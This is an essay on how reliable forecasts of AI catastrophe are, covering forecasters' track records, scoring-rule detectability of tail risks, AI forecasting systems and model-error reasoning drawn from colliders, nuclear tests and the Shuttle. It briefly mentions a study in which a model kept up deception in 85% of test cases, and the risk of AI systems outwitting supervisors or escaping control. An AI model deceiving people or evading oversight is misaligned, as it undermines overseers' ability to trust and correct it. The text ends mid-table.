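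Some forecasts became outdated before the survey closed. In spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked the panel to forecast the length of the longest software tasks that AI would complete with 80% success by the end of the year. The figure was then 1.5 hours, and the median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours. On May 8, three days before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for Anthropic's Mythos model.

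The largest misses were in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey, AI Impacts asked researchers when AI would solve an important open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, which each carry a million-dollar prize. The median answer was about 2054. Todd reports that AI appears to have solved one of them in September 2026, and that by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems. He had given a 7% chance of this happening by the end of 2027. Alexander reports that as late as summer 2026, the best human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance of a Millennium Prize solution that year. This miss alone proves little, since events with a 5% chance should happen one time in twenty, but most of the misses have been in the same direction.

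According to Todd, superforecasters and the general public underestimated AI the most, followed by AI experts. The leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, as was the AI 2027 scenario. Todd says a forecaster would have done well by expecting whatever those leaders predicted for the next six months to take six to 18 months. But most panellists were right that AI would have no large effect on employment or economic output by now.

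### From faster progress to greater risk

People who underestimated how fast AI would improve should usually raise their estimates of catastrophe by the amount their own conditional forecasts imply. Someone who shares the median LEAP expert's views and has become certain of rapid progress should raise their probability of a catastrophe by 2050 from 2% to 5%. The record on tests does not require them to go to 10% or 50%.

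*Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters. The median expert put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with 100,000 deaths at 0.3%. This estimate rose to 1.5% if language models gained several abilities, including matching a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting. An expert who had thought those abilities were years away, and then saw them arrive, would have to multiply the estimate by up to five. But the fivefold increase is itself a judgment that nobody has checked against a record of epidemics.

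Superforecasters might have underestimated AI progress because they assumed that things would go on as before. If that assumption also explains their low estimates of AI risk, their errors about progress are a reason to doubt those estimates. This is probably the strongest inference from the record, but it depends on why they gave low estimates of risk. The record so far doesn't count against a superforecaster who expected powerful AI but thought people would control it.

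A good record of forecasting AI progress doesn't support a high estimate of risk either. Epoch AI found that people who expected machines to surpass human workers at everything by 2030 were no more accurate in their forecasts for 2025 than those who expected it later. Forecasting test scores requires people to judge how much better models will get at tasks with known answers, but to forecast a catastrophe they also have to judge what a system will do when people can't check its work, and how well governments and companies will respond.

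### Accuracy over longer periods

Most of these questions covered between a few months and three years, but many estimates of AI risk run to 2050 or 2100. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* recounts research by the psychologist Barbara Mellers and her colleagues, who studied superforecasters with Tetlock. They found that superforecasters could distinguish events that would happen from those that wouldn't 300 days ahead as reliably as ordinary forecasters could 60 days ahead. That is a large advantage, but it also shows that even superforecasters become less accurate as they predict further ahead. The end of 2050 is about 29 times as far away as the 300 days in that comparison.

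Evidence about somewhat longer periods comes from development economics. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes a survey in which participants forecast the effects of aid programmes two to nine years after launch. Superforecasters were better than academics at estimating the range in which the effects would fall, though the forecasters had similar past programmes to work from.

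Sempere (2023), in *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress*, doubts that skill at short-term forecasting carries over to long-term questions. He suggests that today's forecasters may have adapted to a period of relatively slow technological change, much as startups adapted to low interest rates. Habits that earned good scores in the 2010s could then fail in a decade of rapid change. Forecasters' misses on AI questions since 2022 fit this suggestion.

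More of the tournament's questions will have answers in 2030. One is whether Bostrom will have said by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts gave it 9%. Researchers will then be able to test whether the people who forecast well over eight years have distinctive views about extinction.

### Whether anyone could detect an exaggerated risk

Narayanan and Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that no track record could reveal whether a forecaster exaggerates very small risks. In their thought experiment, one forecaster gives AI extinction a 1% chance and another gives it one in a million. The first may have the better overall score because they do well on everyday questions, and still exaggerate rare dangers ten-thousandfold.

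Two forecasters, F and G, predict events whose true probabilities are spread evenly between 0% and 100%. F always states the true probability. G does the same but never goes below 1%, so she gives 1% to an event with a true probability of 0.2%. How many forecasts would give F a 95% chance of having the better average score?

Write ε for G's lowest forecast, here 0.01.

1. Find F's advantage on rare events. When the true probability p is below ε, F's expected advantage on the log score is p ln(p/ε) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − ε)). This averages about ε/4, or 0.0025. On the Brier score the advantage is (ε − p)², which averages ε²/3, or 0.000033.
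2. Spread that advantage over all events. Only a fraction ε of the events are this rare, so F's average advantage per forecast is about ε²/4 (0.000025) on the log score and ε³/3 (0.00000033) on the Brier score.
3. Allow for luck. Scores vary because likely events sometimes don't happen and unlikely ones do. Narayanan and Kapoor put the variance of a single score at about 0.1 under either rule, so the average of N scores is typically off by √(0.1/N).
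4. Choose N large enough for F's advantage to exceed that error. Ignoring constant factors, this takes about 1/ε⁴ forecasts on the log score, or a hundred million, and about 1/ε⁶ on the Brier score, or a trillion.

Keeping the constant factors makes the result even worse, at about 2 billion and 2 trillion. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that systematic exaggeration of tail risks is "simply empirically undetectable".

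That conclusion assumes that F and G forecast different events, so that differences in luck could outweigh F's small advantage. But forecasting tournaments normally ask everyone the same questions. F and G would give the same answer to 99% of them and receive the same score, so luck on those questions couldn't separate them.

Only the rare events then matter. When one of them doesn't happen, F gains slightly on G. When one does, F loses ln(ε/p) relative to G on the log score. The square of the difference between their scores averages about ε²/4 per question, which is therefore the variance to a very good approximation. F's average advantage is also about ε²/4. The number of questions needed for a 95% chance of F coming out ahead is:

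N ≈ 2.7 × variance / advantage² = 2.7 × 4/ε² ≈ 108,000

The 2.7 is 1.645 squared, where 1.645 is the number of standard deviations that corresponds to a 95% chance. If an organiser asks only about events with a true probability below 1%, the variance and the average advantage both rise to about ε/4, and N falls to 2.7 × 4/ε, or about 1,080.

| How F and G are compared | Log score | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
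| Different events (Narayanan and Kapoor's estimate) | 100 million | 1 trillion |
| Different events, with constant factors | 2 billion | 2 trillion |
| The same events | 108,000 | 81,000 |
| The same events, all below 1% | 1,080 | 810 |

The Brier score needs slightly fewer shared questions than the log score, even though it was thousands of times worse with separate questions. F's advantage on the Brier score is tiny, but so is the part of the luck that doesn't cancel.

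The last row's figure of 1,080 questions is a little too low. The formula assumes that luck follows a bell curve, which is inaccurate when only about five of the 1,080 events would happen. A fuller calculation for the log score gives about 1,400 questions, which is still practical.

Checking calibration directly is simpler and doesn't require a perfect forecaster to compare against. If a forecaster correctly gives a 1% chance to each of 300 independent events, the probability that none of them happens is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. She fails the test if none happens. A forecaster who gives 1% to events that really have a one-in-a-million chance will almost always fail. Testing forecasts of 0.1% in the same way takes about 3,000 events.

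Exaggeration of small risks can sometimes be detected, contrary to Narayanan and Kapoor's general claim. They are right about an ordinary leaderboard that mixes a few rare events with many everyday ones, because the exaggeration would hardly affect anyone's average score. To detect it, an organiser has to collect rare events deliberately and examine them separately. The events also have to be independent. Asking whether an epidemic will reach each of a thousand towns may amount to asking only whether there will be an epidemic.

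People have rarely checked forecasts of serious dangers against what happened. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* reports one small check, which added up the probabilities given to attacks by different groups between 2013 and 2022. The total was 2.75 expected attacks, but apparently only one occurred. This hints that the forecasts were too high, but if they had been right and the attacks independent, there would still have been roughly a 24% chance of at most one attack.

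### The opposite mistake

A forecaster who ignores a rare danger can look good for a long time. Sempere imagines a world with a 2% yearly chance of a worldwide pandemic or some other large catastrophe. Until one happens, someone who forecasts about 0% every year will have a better record than someone who forecasts 2%, and there is a two-thirds chance that this lasts at least 20 years. On the Brier score, the person who forecasts 0% gains 0.0004 on the other forecaster in each quiet year, then loses 0.0396 in the year of the catastrophe, which cancels the gains from 99 quiet years. On the log score, a 0% forecast gets an infinite penalty if the event happens, so they can never recover.

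Narayanan and Kapoor expect this difference to inflate estimates. A forecaster unsure whether the probability is 0.01% or 1% risks a much larger penalty by going too low, so in their view it is rational for her to report the higher end of the range. But under a proper scoring rule, her best answer is the average of the probabilities she considers possible, weighted by how plausible she finds each. If she finds 0.01% and 1% equally plausible, for example, she should report about 0.5%. High values often dominate this average, so people may mistake it for exaggeration.

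Others worry more about underestimates. *Forecasting Future World Events with Neural Networks* warns that current scoring methods don't penalise people enough for ignoring tail risks, and that forecasters have shown their value mainly for events with probabilities between about 5% and 95%. *The Probability Conflation* (2023), a reply to Tetlock by the risk analyst Nassim Taleb and others, points out that the hedge funds with the best records before 2008 were the most vulnerable to that year's crash.

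Someone who gives extinction a 0% chance will have a perfect record for as long as there is anyone to keep one.

### Whether the skill would carry over

Suppose a forecaster passed the test with a thousand rare events, such as bank failures, dam collapses and coups. That would show her small probabilities deserve attention. She probably would have found good reference classes and adjusted sensibly from them, since records of failed banks and collapsed dams go back a long way. Extinction from AI has no such record, so she couldn't use that method to estimate its probability.

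Narayanan and Kapoor illustrate this with a forecaster who is excellent at predicting elections but also predicts, without evidence, that aliens will land within a year. The forecaster's election record wouldn't justify preparing for aliens, because the two subjects are too different for the skill to transfer. This argument is better than the one about scoring. The tournament results support it too, since the superforecasters, who had developed their skill mostly on other subjects, were worse than the experts at predicting AI test scores.

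But similarity is a matter of degree here as well. A record of forecasting AI incidents in which ten people died, a billion dollars was stolen or a company withdrew a model would be more relevant than a record on elections. A forecaster whose 5% predictions about AI incidents came true 5% of the time would deserve some trust on larger incidents. That trust should shrink as the forecasts move towards systems that can outwit their supervisors, because no incident so far has involved one. A good record could therefore be useful evidence that a forecaster's estimate of the risk of criminals using AI to cause a catastrophe is reliable, but much weaker evidence for an estimate of the risk of permanently losing control of AI.

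### AI systems as forecasters

A human forecaster would struggle to carefully answer a thousand questions about rare events, but an AI model can do it in a day. The most accurate AI systems are now about as good as the best people on ordinary forecasting questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's ForecastBench compares AI systems with superforecasters on two kinds of question. Dataset questions concern published series such as share prices, and market questions come from prediction platforms where people bet or forecast. In July 2026, the institute reported in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. A system from Cassi AI ranked above the superforecasters' median on market questions.

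The institute had extrapolated the trend in an earlier post, *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*. It measured the superforecasters' lead at 0.017 Brier points, about a year of progress, and projected that AI would catch up in November 2026, with a range from January 2026 to November 2027. AIs have also done well in other contests. The Hindustan Times reported that an AI won the Metaculus Cup for the first time on September 5, and that other AIs came second and fifth. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with an AI forecasting company, describes such results as closer to exhibition matches than to strict head-to-head tests, but the forecaster no longer thinks anyone can dismiss AI forecasters.

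Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, disputes the parity claim. It objects in *Not So Fast* that the human forecasts were made in 2024 by people who rarely updated them and worked largely alone, whereas superforecasters normally discuss questions in teams. The institute agrees that comparing those forecasts with today's AI requires an extrapolation that becomes less reliable over time. It planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

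Good Judgment also suspects that AI systems copy market prices. In an earlier test, forecasts by OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it was given. Dominus (2026) calculated in *The copier line* that 442 ForecastBench entrants had done worse on market questions than the prices they received, and that none had clearly done better once he adjusted for the number of entrants. Cassi's system and the superforecaster median came closest. A few AI companies have made money by betting against market prices, so copying can't explain every success. One developer at Preseen turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months, though the most successful of many bettors is likely to have been lucky as well as skilled.

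Copying matters for AI risk because there is no well-informed market price for the end of the world. A forecasting system that does well by copying market prices would have to rely on published estimates instead, and those estimates are themselves in dispute.

### The Automated AI Risk Outlook

In September 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute launched the Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO), the dashboard that Harford described. Each week, four leading AI models search the web, read sources and submit probabilities with short explanations, as the institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026) explains. The dashboard shows their median. The first models were OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.5 Pro and Anthropic's Fable 5.1 and Opus 5. On September 10, they gave these probabilities of an AI-caused catastrophe that kills at least 10% of humanity, compared here with the LEAP experts' answers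 to a similar question:

| | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIRO, median of four models | 0.47% | 6% | 12.3% |
| LEAP, median expert | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |

The models' probability is fairly close to the experts' for 2030 but three times as high for 2050. The models also differ from one another, with Opus 5 giving 1.5% for 2050 and GPT-6 Astra giving 7.5%. Because the number of models is even, the published median is the average of the two middle answers, so replacing one model could change it noticeably.

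The institute gives three main reasons to take these forecasts seriously. AI models have become much better at forecasting, and one reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench. They can also answer far more questions than people can, without getting tired, and update their forecasts as soon as something happens. The second and third reasons make AIRO convenient, but only the first is evidence of accuracy. That evidence comes from questions that resolve within months or a few years, so ForecastBench can't test a forecast for 2050.

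AI models, like people, are weak at forecasting AI itself. Alexander calls the field a forecasting anomaly because methods that work almost everywhere else have underestimated AI progress year after year. He also reports that when the institute tested AI models on conditional forecasts about a year earlier, they did much worse than on ordinary questions, and the experts he spoke to thought the models were still behind top superforecasters. One of AIRO's more interesting results relies on conditional forecasts. When each model assumed that AI capabilities six months later would be at the 75th percentile of its own forecast, its probability of an AI catastrophe by 2030 rose by a factor of 1.42.

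A different experiment gives reason to worry about overestimates. In *Is Capability a Liability?*, Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026) had AI models forecast quantities whose growth accelerates and may then suddenly stop or reverse, such as epidemics, house prices in a bubble and prices during hyperinflation. On measles in the United States between 1928 and 1962, more capable models made better forecasts two weeks ahead but worse ones 16 to 20 weeks ahead. They detected the growth but set their high-end estimates too high, and most outbreaks then subsided. One forecast of Brazilian inflation included a note that a currency reform might stop it but still followed the trend, and its central estimate was about seven million times too high.

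The Brier scores used in most AI forecasting tests didn't reveal this failure, because yes-or-no questions don't test forecasts of how far an outcome will exceed a threshold. In a strategy game the researchers used as a test, more capable models got better Brier scores but made worse forecasts of the full range of outcomes. AI progress is also a fast-growing trend that might break. AIRO's long-run estimates could be too high if the models extrapolate this trend too far, or too low if they underestimate progress, as they have recently, and nobody knows which error is larger.

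The models may also be repeating what people have written. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* surveyed 241 language models and found a median estimate of 10%, and 18% of the models' explanations mentioned surveys, experts, forecasters or similar sources. More expensive models gave higher estimates, rising from about 7% for the cheapest to 13% for the most expensive, while letting models reason for longer barely changed their answers. More capable models might estimate the risk more accurately, or they might have absorbed more of the writing about it. AIRO's models can also look up other people's forecasts on the web, including LEAP's, so their agreement with the experts about 2030 isn't independent confirmation.

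AIRO's forecasts of smaller harms will be easier to check. The dashboard covers epidemics, cyberattacks and incidents in which AI systems act against their developers' intentions, with thresholds low enough that some of these events may occur within a few years. Researchers could group the forecasts by probability and compare each group with what happened, as in the test with 300 events. They would have to count incidents rather than weekly updates, because 50 forecasts of the same cyberattack share one outcome.

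## Allowing for the chance that the model is wrong

A forecaster with an excellent record can still make a mistake in the reasoning behind one particular estimate. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, worked out how this possibility affects very small probabilities. If a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion, they argue, that is really the chance of catastrophe *if the report's argument is sound*. The chance that the argument has a hidden flaw may be far larger than one in a billion. For a catastrophe X, the full probability is:

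P(X) = P(X if sound) × P(sound) + P(X if unsound) × P(unsound)

Suppose a model gives a risk of one in a billion and is 99.9% likely to be sound, and that the risk is 1% if it isn't:

- Sound: 0.999 × 0.000000001, or about one in a billion
- Unsound: 0.001 × 0.01, or one in 100,000

The total is about one in 100,000, ten thousand times the model's figure. Almost all of it comes from the case in which the model is wrong. Ord and his co-authors use a milder example, with a one in a thousand chance of a flaw and a one in a thousand risk if there is one. The total is then just over one in a million, still a thousand times the original estimate.

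An argument can fail because of its theory, its model or its calculations. Lord Kelvin used the Earth's heat to calculate that the planet was 20 to 40 million years old, but his theory was inadequate because nobody yet knew about radioactive decay, which produces more heat. A model can leave out something that the theory covers. A calculation error caused NASA to lose a Mars probe in 1999, when a contractor's software used imperial units where NASA's expected metric ones. To estimate the chance that an argument is sound, a reader can multiply the chance that the theory is adequate, the chance that the model is adequate if the theory is, and the chance that the calculations are correct.

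### Particle colliders

When physicists assessed whether particle colliders could destroy the Earth, they had far better theories than anyone has for AI. One fear about the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider was that it might produce "strange matter", a hypothetical substance that could convert ordinary matter into more of itself. An influential analysis put the risk below two in a billion per year of operation, based on the fact that cosmic rays have caused similar collisions throughout the universe for billions of years without destroying the stars.

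Ord and colleagues counted about 30 steps in that analysis. If each step had only a one in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of at least one error would be 0.3%. The possibility of error would then add less than two in a billion to the total risk only if the risk given an error were below about one in 1.5 million.

The analysis did have a flaw. Five years after the collider started running, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out that the analysis ignored survivorship bias, which makes the Earth's survival weaker evidence of safety than it seems. When they corrected for this, they put the risk below one in a trillion per year, which was below the original limit. Experts had missed a gap in a safety argument on which the whole planet depended, but fixing it revealed no danger. For the formula, this suggests that flaws are fairly common but don't usually mean disaster.

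For the Large Hadron Collider near Geneva, the worry was black holes. Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano gave three arguments in 2008, each of which covers the failure of the one before:

1. Several theories imply that any black hole the collider made would evaporate at once.
2. If black holes didn't evaporate, they would probably keep their electric charge. Cosmic rays would then already have left dangerous ones in the Earth.
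3. If they were both stable and neutral, they would either take longer to swallow the Earth than it will naturally last, or grow so fast that some stars astronomers observe would no longer exist.

If each argument had a 1% chance of failing and the three were independent, the chance of all three failing would be one in a million. Arguments by the same two physicists, using some of the same physics, are unlikely to be fully independent, but three still provide much more assurance than one.

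*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that Mangano gave a risk below 10⁻⁴⁰ at an Oxford conference, though he and Giddings didn't publish a probability. The paper objects that the chance of the estimate being wrong is much larger than that. Even if the chance of a flaw were only one in a million, and the risk given a flaw were also one in a million, the overall risk would be about 10⁻¹², or 10²⁸ times his figure. A theory can imply a risk as low as 10⁻⁴⁰, but nobody can be sure enough of the theory to put the actual risk that low.

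Ord and his co-authors then asked how low the risk had to be for the collider to be acceptable. If society would tolerate 1,000 expected deaths, the probability of destroying the Earth and its 6.5 billion people had to be below about 1.5 in ten million. With a one in 10,000 chance of a flaw in the safety argument, the risk given a flaw had to be under 0.15%, and they thought it too bold to assume this without further argument. That seems too strict, because many possible flaws, such as a slip in one of several overlapping calculations, would leave the danger as remote as before. The collider has since run for years without incident, which is evidence against a large risk, but we would expect the same record whether the risk was one in a million or 10⁻⁴⁰.

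### Bombs, reactors and the Space Shuttle

The error in the Castle Bravo nuclear test was much easier to see. On March 1, 1954, the United States exploded a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll. The National Security Archive's *60th Anniversary of Castle BRAVO Nuclear Test* (2014) gives the planned yield as 6 megatons and the actual yield as 15. The designers understood nuclear physics well, but their model left out a reaction. They had assumed that lithium-7, which made up most of the lithium in the fuel, would contribute almost nothing, but it supplied much of the explosion's energy.

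Other predictions in the same test series were also far off. The Romeo device yielded 11 megatons instead of the predicted 4, and Koon yielded 0.11 instead of 1, below even the bottom of its predicted range. Model errors went in both directions, even though the designers were specialists who knew how much was at stake.

*Castle Bravo Fifty Years of Legend and Lore* (Kunkle and Ristvet, 2013) reports that the organisers of the Bravo test allowed for a yield above the likely one, although the usual story is that an unexpectedly large explosion spread fallout over inhabited islands. The scientists in charge had asked the designers for a maximum possible yield as well as a likely one, and the designers had calculated a maximum of about 15 megatons. The organisers based the protection of people on the maximum and the protection of equipment on the likely value. William Ogle, who led the scientific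 group, kept aircraft far enough away for an even larger explosion, which may have prevented immediate deaths.

This was a practical way to allow for a wrong model of the yield, but it didn't protect the islanders from a separate error in the fallout forecast. Hours before the test, officers judged that no fallout should reach Rongelap, the nearest inhabited atoll to the east. Fallout from the upper part of the cloud landed there, and about 665 people on several atolls received excessive radiation. Kunkle and Ristvet conclude that even the planned yield would have contaminated the islands.

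Nobody could simply measure the risk of nuclear reactor accidents. The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975) estimated it over three years, with about 70 person-years of work led by Norman Rasmussen, a professor of nuclear engineering. His team traced how pumps, valves and operators could fail, estimated a probability for each failure and combined the probabilities. The team put a person's yearly chance of dying in an accident at any of 100 reactors at one in five billion, and reported that its accident probabilities could be too high or too low by a factor of about five.

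A review group led by the physicist Harold Lewis could not determine whether the study's probability of a core melt was too high or too low, but its members were certain that the study understated the uncertainty (Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues, 1978, *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*). The study had probably exaggerated some dangers, for instance by not accounting for operators' ability to improvise during an accident. It had also dealt poorly with common-cause failures, where one event disables several safety systems at once.

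A shared cause of failure can greatly increase the risk. If three backup pumps each have an independent 1% chance of failing, the chance that all three fail is one in a million. If there is also a one in a thousand chance of a fire that disables all of them, the risk is about a thousand times as high. Lewis and his colleagues added that no list of possible accidents can be complete, so any calculation of this kind remains open to doubt.

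In January 1979 the commission accepted these criticisms, and its chairman told Congress that it no longer considered the study's estimate of overall risk reliable (Hendrie 1979). The commission still supported wider use of the method, for example to compare designs. Lewis said on The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's *Nuclear Reactors* that his review made the safety of nuclear power less certain, but didn't show that it was less safe than people had thought. The contractor Science Applications, Inc.'s *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review* argued that the study's average was most likely 12 times too high, but agreed that its error bars were far too narrow.

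Ten weeks after the commission's statement, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The accident involved a small coolant leak and operator mistakes, both of which the study had identified as important sources of risk. Lewis's group had complained that the commission wasn't giving these risks enough attention. According to the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, the accident restored the study's credibility. The study had been more useful for identifying how reactors could fail than for estimating how often they would.

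Estimates for the Space Shuttle differed even more widely. The physicist Richard Feynman, who helped investigate the loss of *Challenger* in 1986, found that estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle on a given flight ranged from about one in 100 among working engineers to one in 100,000 among managers. By the end of the programme, NASA had lost two shuttles in 135 flights, or about one in 68.

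| Chance of loss per flight | Expected losses in 135 flights | Chance of two or more |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1.35 | 39% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.00135 | About 1 in 1.1 million |

Two losses fit the engineers' estimate well and make the managers' estimate almost impossible to believe. Someone in 1985 who gave the managers a 90% chance of being right, and otherwise accepted the engineers' estimate, would have calculated a risk of about one in 1,000 (0.9 × 0.00001 + 0.1 × 0.01). That is still too low, but it is a hundred times the managers' estimate.

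*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) compares the *Challenger* engineers with people who warn about AI. It argues that the engineers had no large statistical trials either, and that the evidence in the two cases differs only in degree. That difference is large, though, because the engineers had seen damaged seals from earlier flights of the same rocket, whereas nobody has examined a superintelligent system that nearly escaped control.

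### Applying the formula to AI

The chance of error matters for colliders because the calculated risk is so tiny. Ord and his co-authors note that it matters little for moderate probabilities, where it might change 10% to 10.001%, but this assumes a strong argument. Although estimates of AI risk are moderate, the arguments behind them are weak enough that the chance of error matters a great deal.

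Suppose a model such as Carlsmith's chain of steps gives a 5% chance of catastrophe. A reader might see a 60% chance that its theory of why AI systems would seek power is adequate, a 50% chance that the chain is an adequate model if the theory is, and a nearly 100% chance that the multiplication is correct. The model would then have about a 30% chance of being sound. The reader's numbers are invented, but they aren't unusually harsh.

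The reader also needs a probability of catastrophe in case the model is unsound. A sceptic might say 0.01%, and a worried person 30%:

- Sceptic: 0.3 × 5% + 0.7 × 0.01% = 1.5%
- Worried person: 0.3 × 5% + 0.7 × 30% = 22.5%

They agree completely about the model and how far to trust it, yet one total is 15 times the other. For the worried person, 21 of the 22.5 percentage points come from the case that the model doesn't describe. A better model would narrow the gap:

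| Chance the model is sound | Sceptic's total | Worried person's total |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.5% | 22.5% |
| 60% | 3.0% | 15% |
| 90% | 4.5% | 7.5% |
| 99% | 4.95% | 5.25% |

If the model is unsound, the risk depends on what is wrong with it. If the flaw is that capable AI systems don't tend to seek power, the risk may be very low. If the chain left out other routes to disaster, the risk may be higher than 5%. Someone who considers these flaws equally likely, and puts the risk at 0.01% for the first and 30% for the second, gets a total of 12%. Almost all of that total comes from the 30% estimate, which has no model behind it.

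### Whether anyone can estimate the chance of error

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor use the chance of model error as an objection to risk forecasts. They quote Bostrom, who says forecasters must take the unreliability of their own assessments into account, and that this factor often dominates for unlikely disasters. They find that reasonable, but argue that no model can estimate the probability that it is itself wrong, or what the risk would be in that case. They conclude that a forecaster who follows Bostrom's advice must add guesses to the model's result, which makes the final number a guess too.

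Ord and colleagues accept the premise, writing that an argument can allow for errors in some of its parts, but only a further argument could account for the chance that the whole is flawed. The same is true of the asteroid calculation that Narayanan and Kapoor respect, because nobody can derive the chance that it contains a mistake. That chance has to be guessed, but the guess matters less for asteroids, where independent checks and a long record of observations leave little room for it. For AI, it can supply more than nine tenths of the total estimate.

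The further argument can use evidence, however. The error rates of past scientific work provide a rough base rate:

| Kind of error | Rate |
|---|---|
| Retractions among biomedical papers | 0.006% |
| Estimated retractions if every journal got the scrutiny of the top ones | 0.1–1% |
| Wrong doses when hospitals give medicines | 1–2% |
| Flawed statistical results in a sample from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* | About 11% |

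In one count, about 62% of retractions were due to honest mistakes rather than misconduct. Ord and his co-authors treat the retraction rate as a lower limit on the rate of serious flaws, since many flawed papers are never retracted. They also suggest that one in a thousand is a reasonable estimate of the chance of a slip in each simple calculation. At these rates, no single argument justifies believing that the risk is one in a billion.

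They are less helpful for AI. The highest rate in the table is more than a thousand times the lowest, which is the reference class problem again. None of these studies tried to forecast an unprecedented technology, either. Models of AI progress are a closer comparison, and their record is much worse. Cotra's biological anchors model and the AI Futures Project's August 2026 model both produced forecasts that were badly wrong. These are only two cases, and both concern when advanced AI will arrive, but they make a 70% chance of a serious flaw in a model of catastrophe seem plausible.

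Error rates also supply only one of the two missing numbers, because they can suggest how often arguments fail but not how likely a catastrophe is when one does. Estimating the second number would require a record of what happened after many safety arguments failed, and nobody has collected one for AI. So the reply to Narayanan and Kapoor is a good argument against excessive confidence in a very low number, but it doesn't provide a tested method for estimating AI risk.

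Ord and his co-authors also apply their argument to itself. Suppose there is a 90% chance that they are wrong and that people should take a report's risk estimate of one in a billion at face value. If their method gives one in a million, the combined estimate is 0.9 × 10⁻⁹ + 0.1 × 10⁻⁶, or about one in ten million, which is still about a hundred times the report's figure.

### When allowing for error lowers an estimate

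The formula gives a weighted average, so the total lies between the model's estimate and the probability a person would give if the model were unsound. Allowing for error raises the estimate only if that second probability is higher.

| Model's estimate | Chance it is sound | Risk if unsound | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| One in a billion | 99.9% | 1% | One in 100,000 |
| 5% | 30% | 30% | 22.5% |
| 5% | 30% | 5% | 5% |
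| 5% | 30% | 1% | 2.2% |
| 99.99% | 90% | 20% | 92% |

*Confidence levels inside and outside an argument* gives the example of an election model that puts a candidate's chance of winning at 999,999,999 in a billion. The possibility that the model is flawed should move people back towards the 50% they would have given without it. In a fair lottery with a billion players, by contrast, doubts about a model of how the draw works don't change a player's one in a billion chance, because someone who knew only the number of players would give the same answer.

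Ignorance is therefore not a reason for a high number. titotal criticises an essay for calling it overconfident to give less than a one in 10,000 chance that someone will deliberately steer an asteroid into the Earth this century. Very few people would want to do it, they would need the help of dozens or hundreds of others, and hitting a planet is harder than missing one. Reasons like these can justify a very low probability without a formal model. A sceptic who puts the chance of catastrophe at 0.01% if the model is wrong needs comparable reasons why AI is unlikely to cause one in some way the model missed, and a worried person who puts it at 30% needs reasons to think it that likely.

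Extremely high estimates are as vulnerable to error as extremely low ones. Yampolskiy's estimate of 99.99% leaves a 0.01% chance of survival. If his argument had a 10% chance of being flawed, and the risk were 20% if it was flawed, the chance of survival would be about 8%, or 800 times as high.

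## Stating how much is unknown

Allowing for error can change an estimate a lot, but the result is still one number. As in Alexander's coin example, people with very different amounts of evidence can report the same number.

The difference matters when new evidence arrives. Suppose one coin has landed heads 500 times in 1,000 tosses and nobody has tossed a second coin. Laplace's rule of succession gives both a 50% chance of heads. If each coin then lands heads ten times in a row, the chance of another head rises to 50.5% for the well-tested coin and 92% for the new one. Alexander advised asking forecasters how much evidence they have. Researchers have proposed several standard ways for forecasters to answer.

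### Belief, plausibility and probability

Andrew Lohn, a senior fellow at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, makes a proposal specifically for AI risk in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (2026). He separates randomness (aleatoric uncertainty) from ignorance (epistemic uncertainty). Someone rolling an ordinary die faces only randomness, because they know what is on every side.

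Lohn then imagines a die with three visible sides, one with a star and two blank, and three sides that nobody has seen. Three similar questions about the next roll have different answers:

| Question | Answer | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| How strongly does the evidence support a star? (belief) | 1/6, or 17% | One side definitely has a star |
| How likely is a star? (probability) | 1/3, or 33% | One of the three visible sides has a star, and the hidden sides may be similar |
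| How plausible is a star? (plausibility) | 4/6, or 67% | Only two sides definitely have no star |

The gap between belief and plausibility is 3/6, the share of sides nobody has seen. Looking at the hidden sides would close the gap, but the roll would still be random.

Lohn thinks most of the uncertainty about AI catastrophe comes from ignorance. For example, researchers can measure how often a model keeps up a deception in a test, and one study found a rate of 85%. But they still don't know when a model would start deceiving people outside a test or how society would respond.

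Belief and plausibility come from Dempster-Shafer theory, which the statisticians Arthur Dempster and Glenn Shafer developed in the 1960s and 1970s. The plausibility of an outcome is 100% minus the belief in its opposite. Unlike probabilities, the beliefs in an outcome and its opposite don't have to add up to 100%. If a witness who is 80% reliable accuses Colonel Mustard of murder, the testimony supports an 80% belief that he is guilty but no belief that he is innocent, since an unreliable witness may still name the right person.

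### Two ways to reach 25%

Lohn suggests describing an expert's view with three numbers that add up to 1: certainty that a catastrophe will happen (C), certainty that it won't (N), and ignorance (I). The half-seen die gives [1/6, 2/6, 3/6]. Belief is C, and plausibility is C + I. Lohn calculates probability as C/(C + N), which leaves ignorance out.

| Triplet [C, N, I] | Belief | Plausibility | Probability |
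|---|---|---|---|
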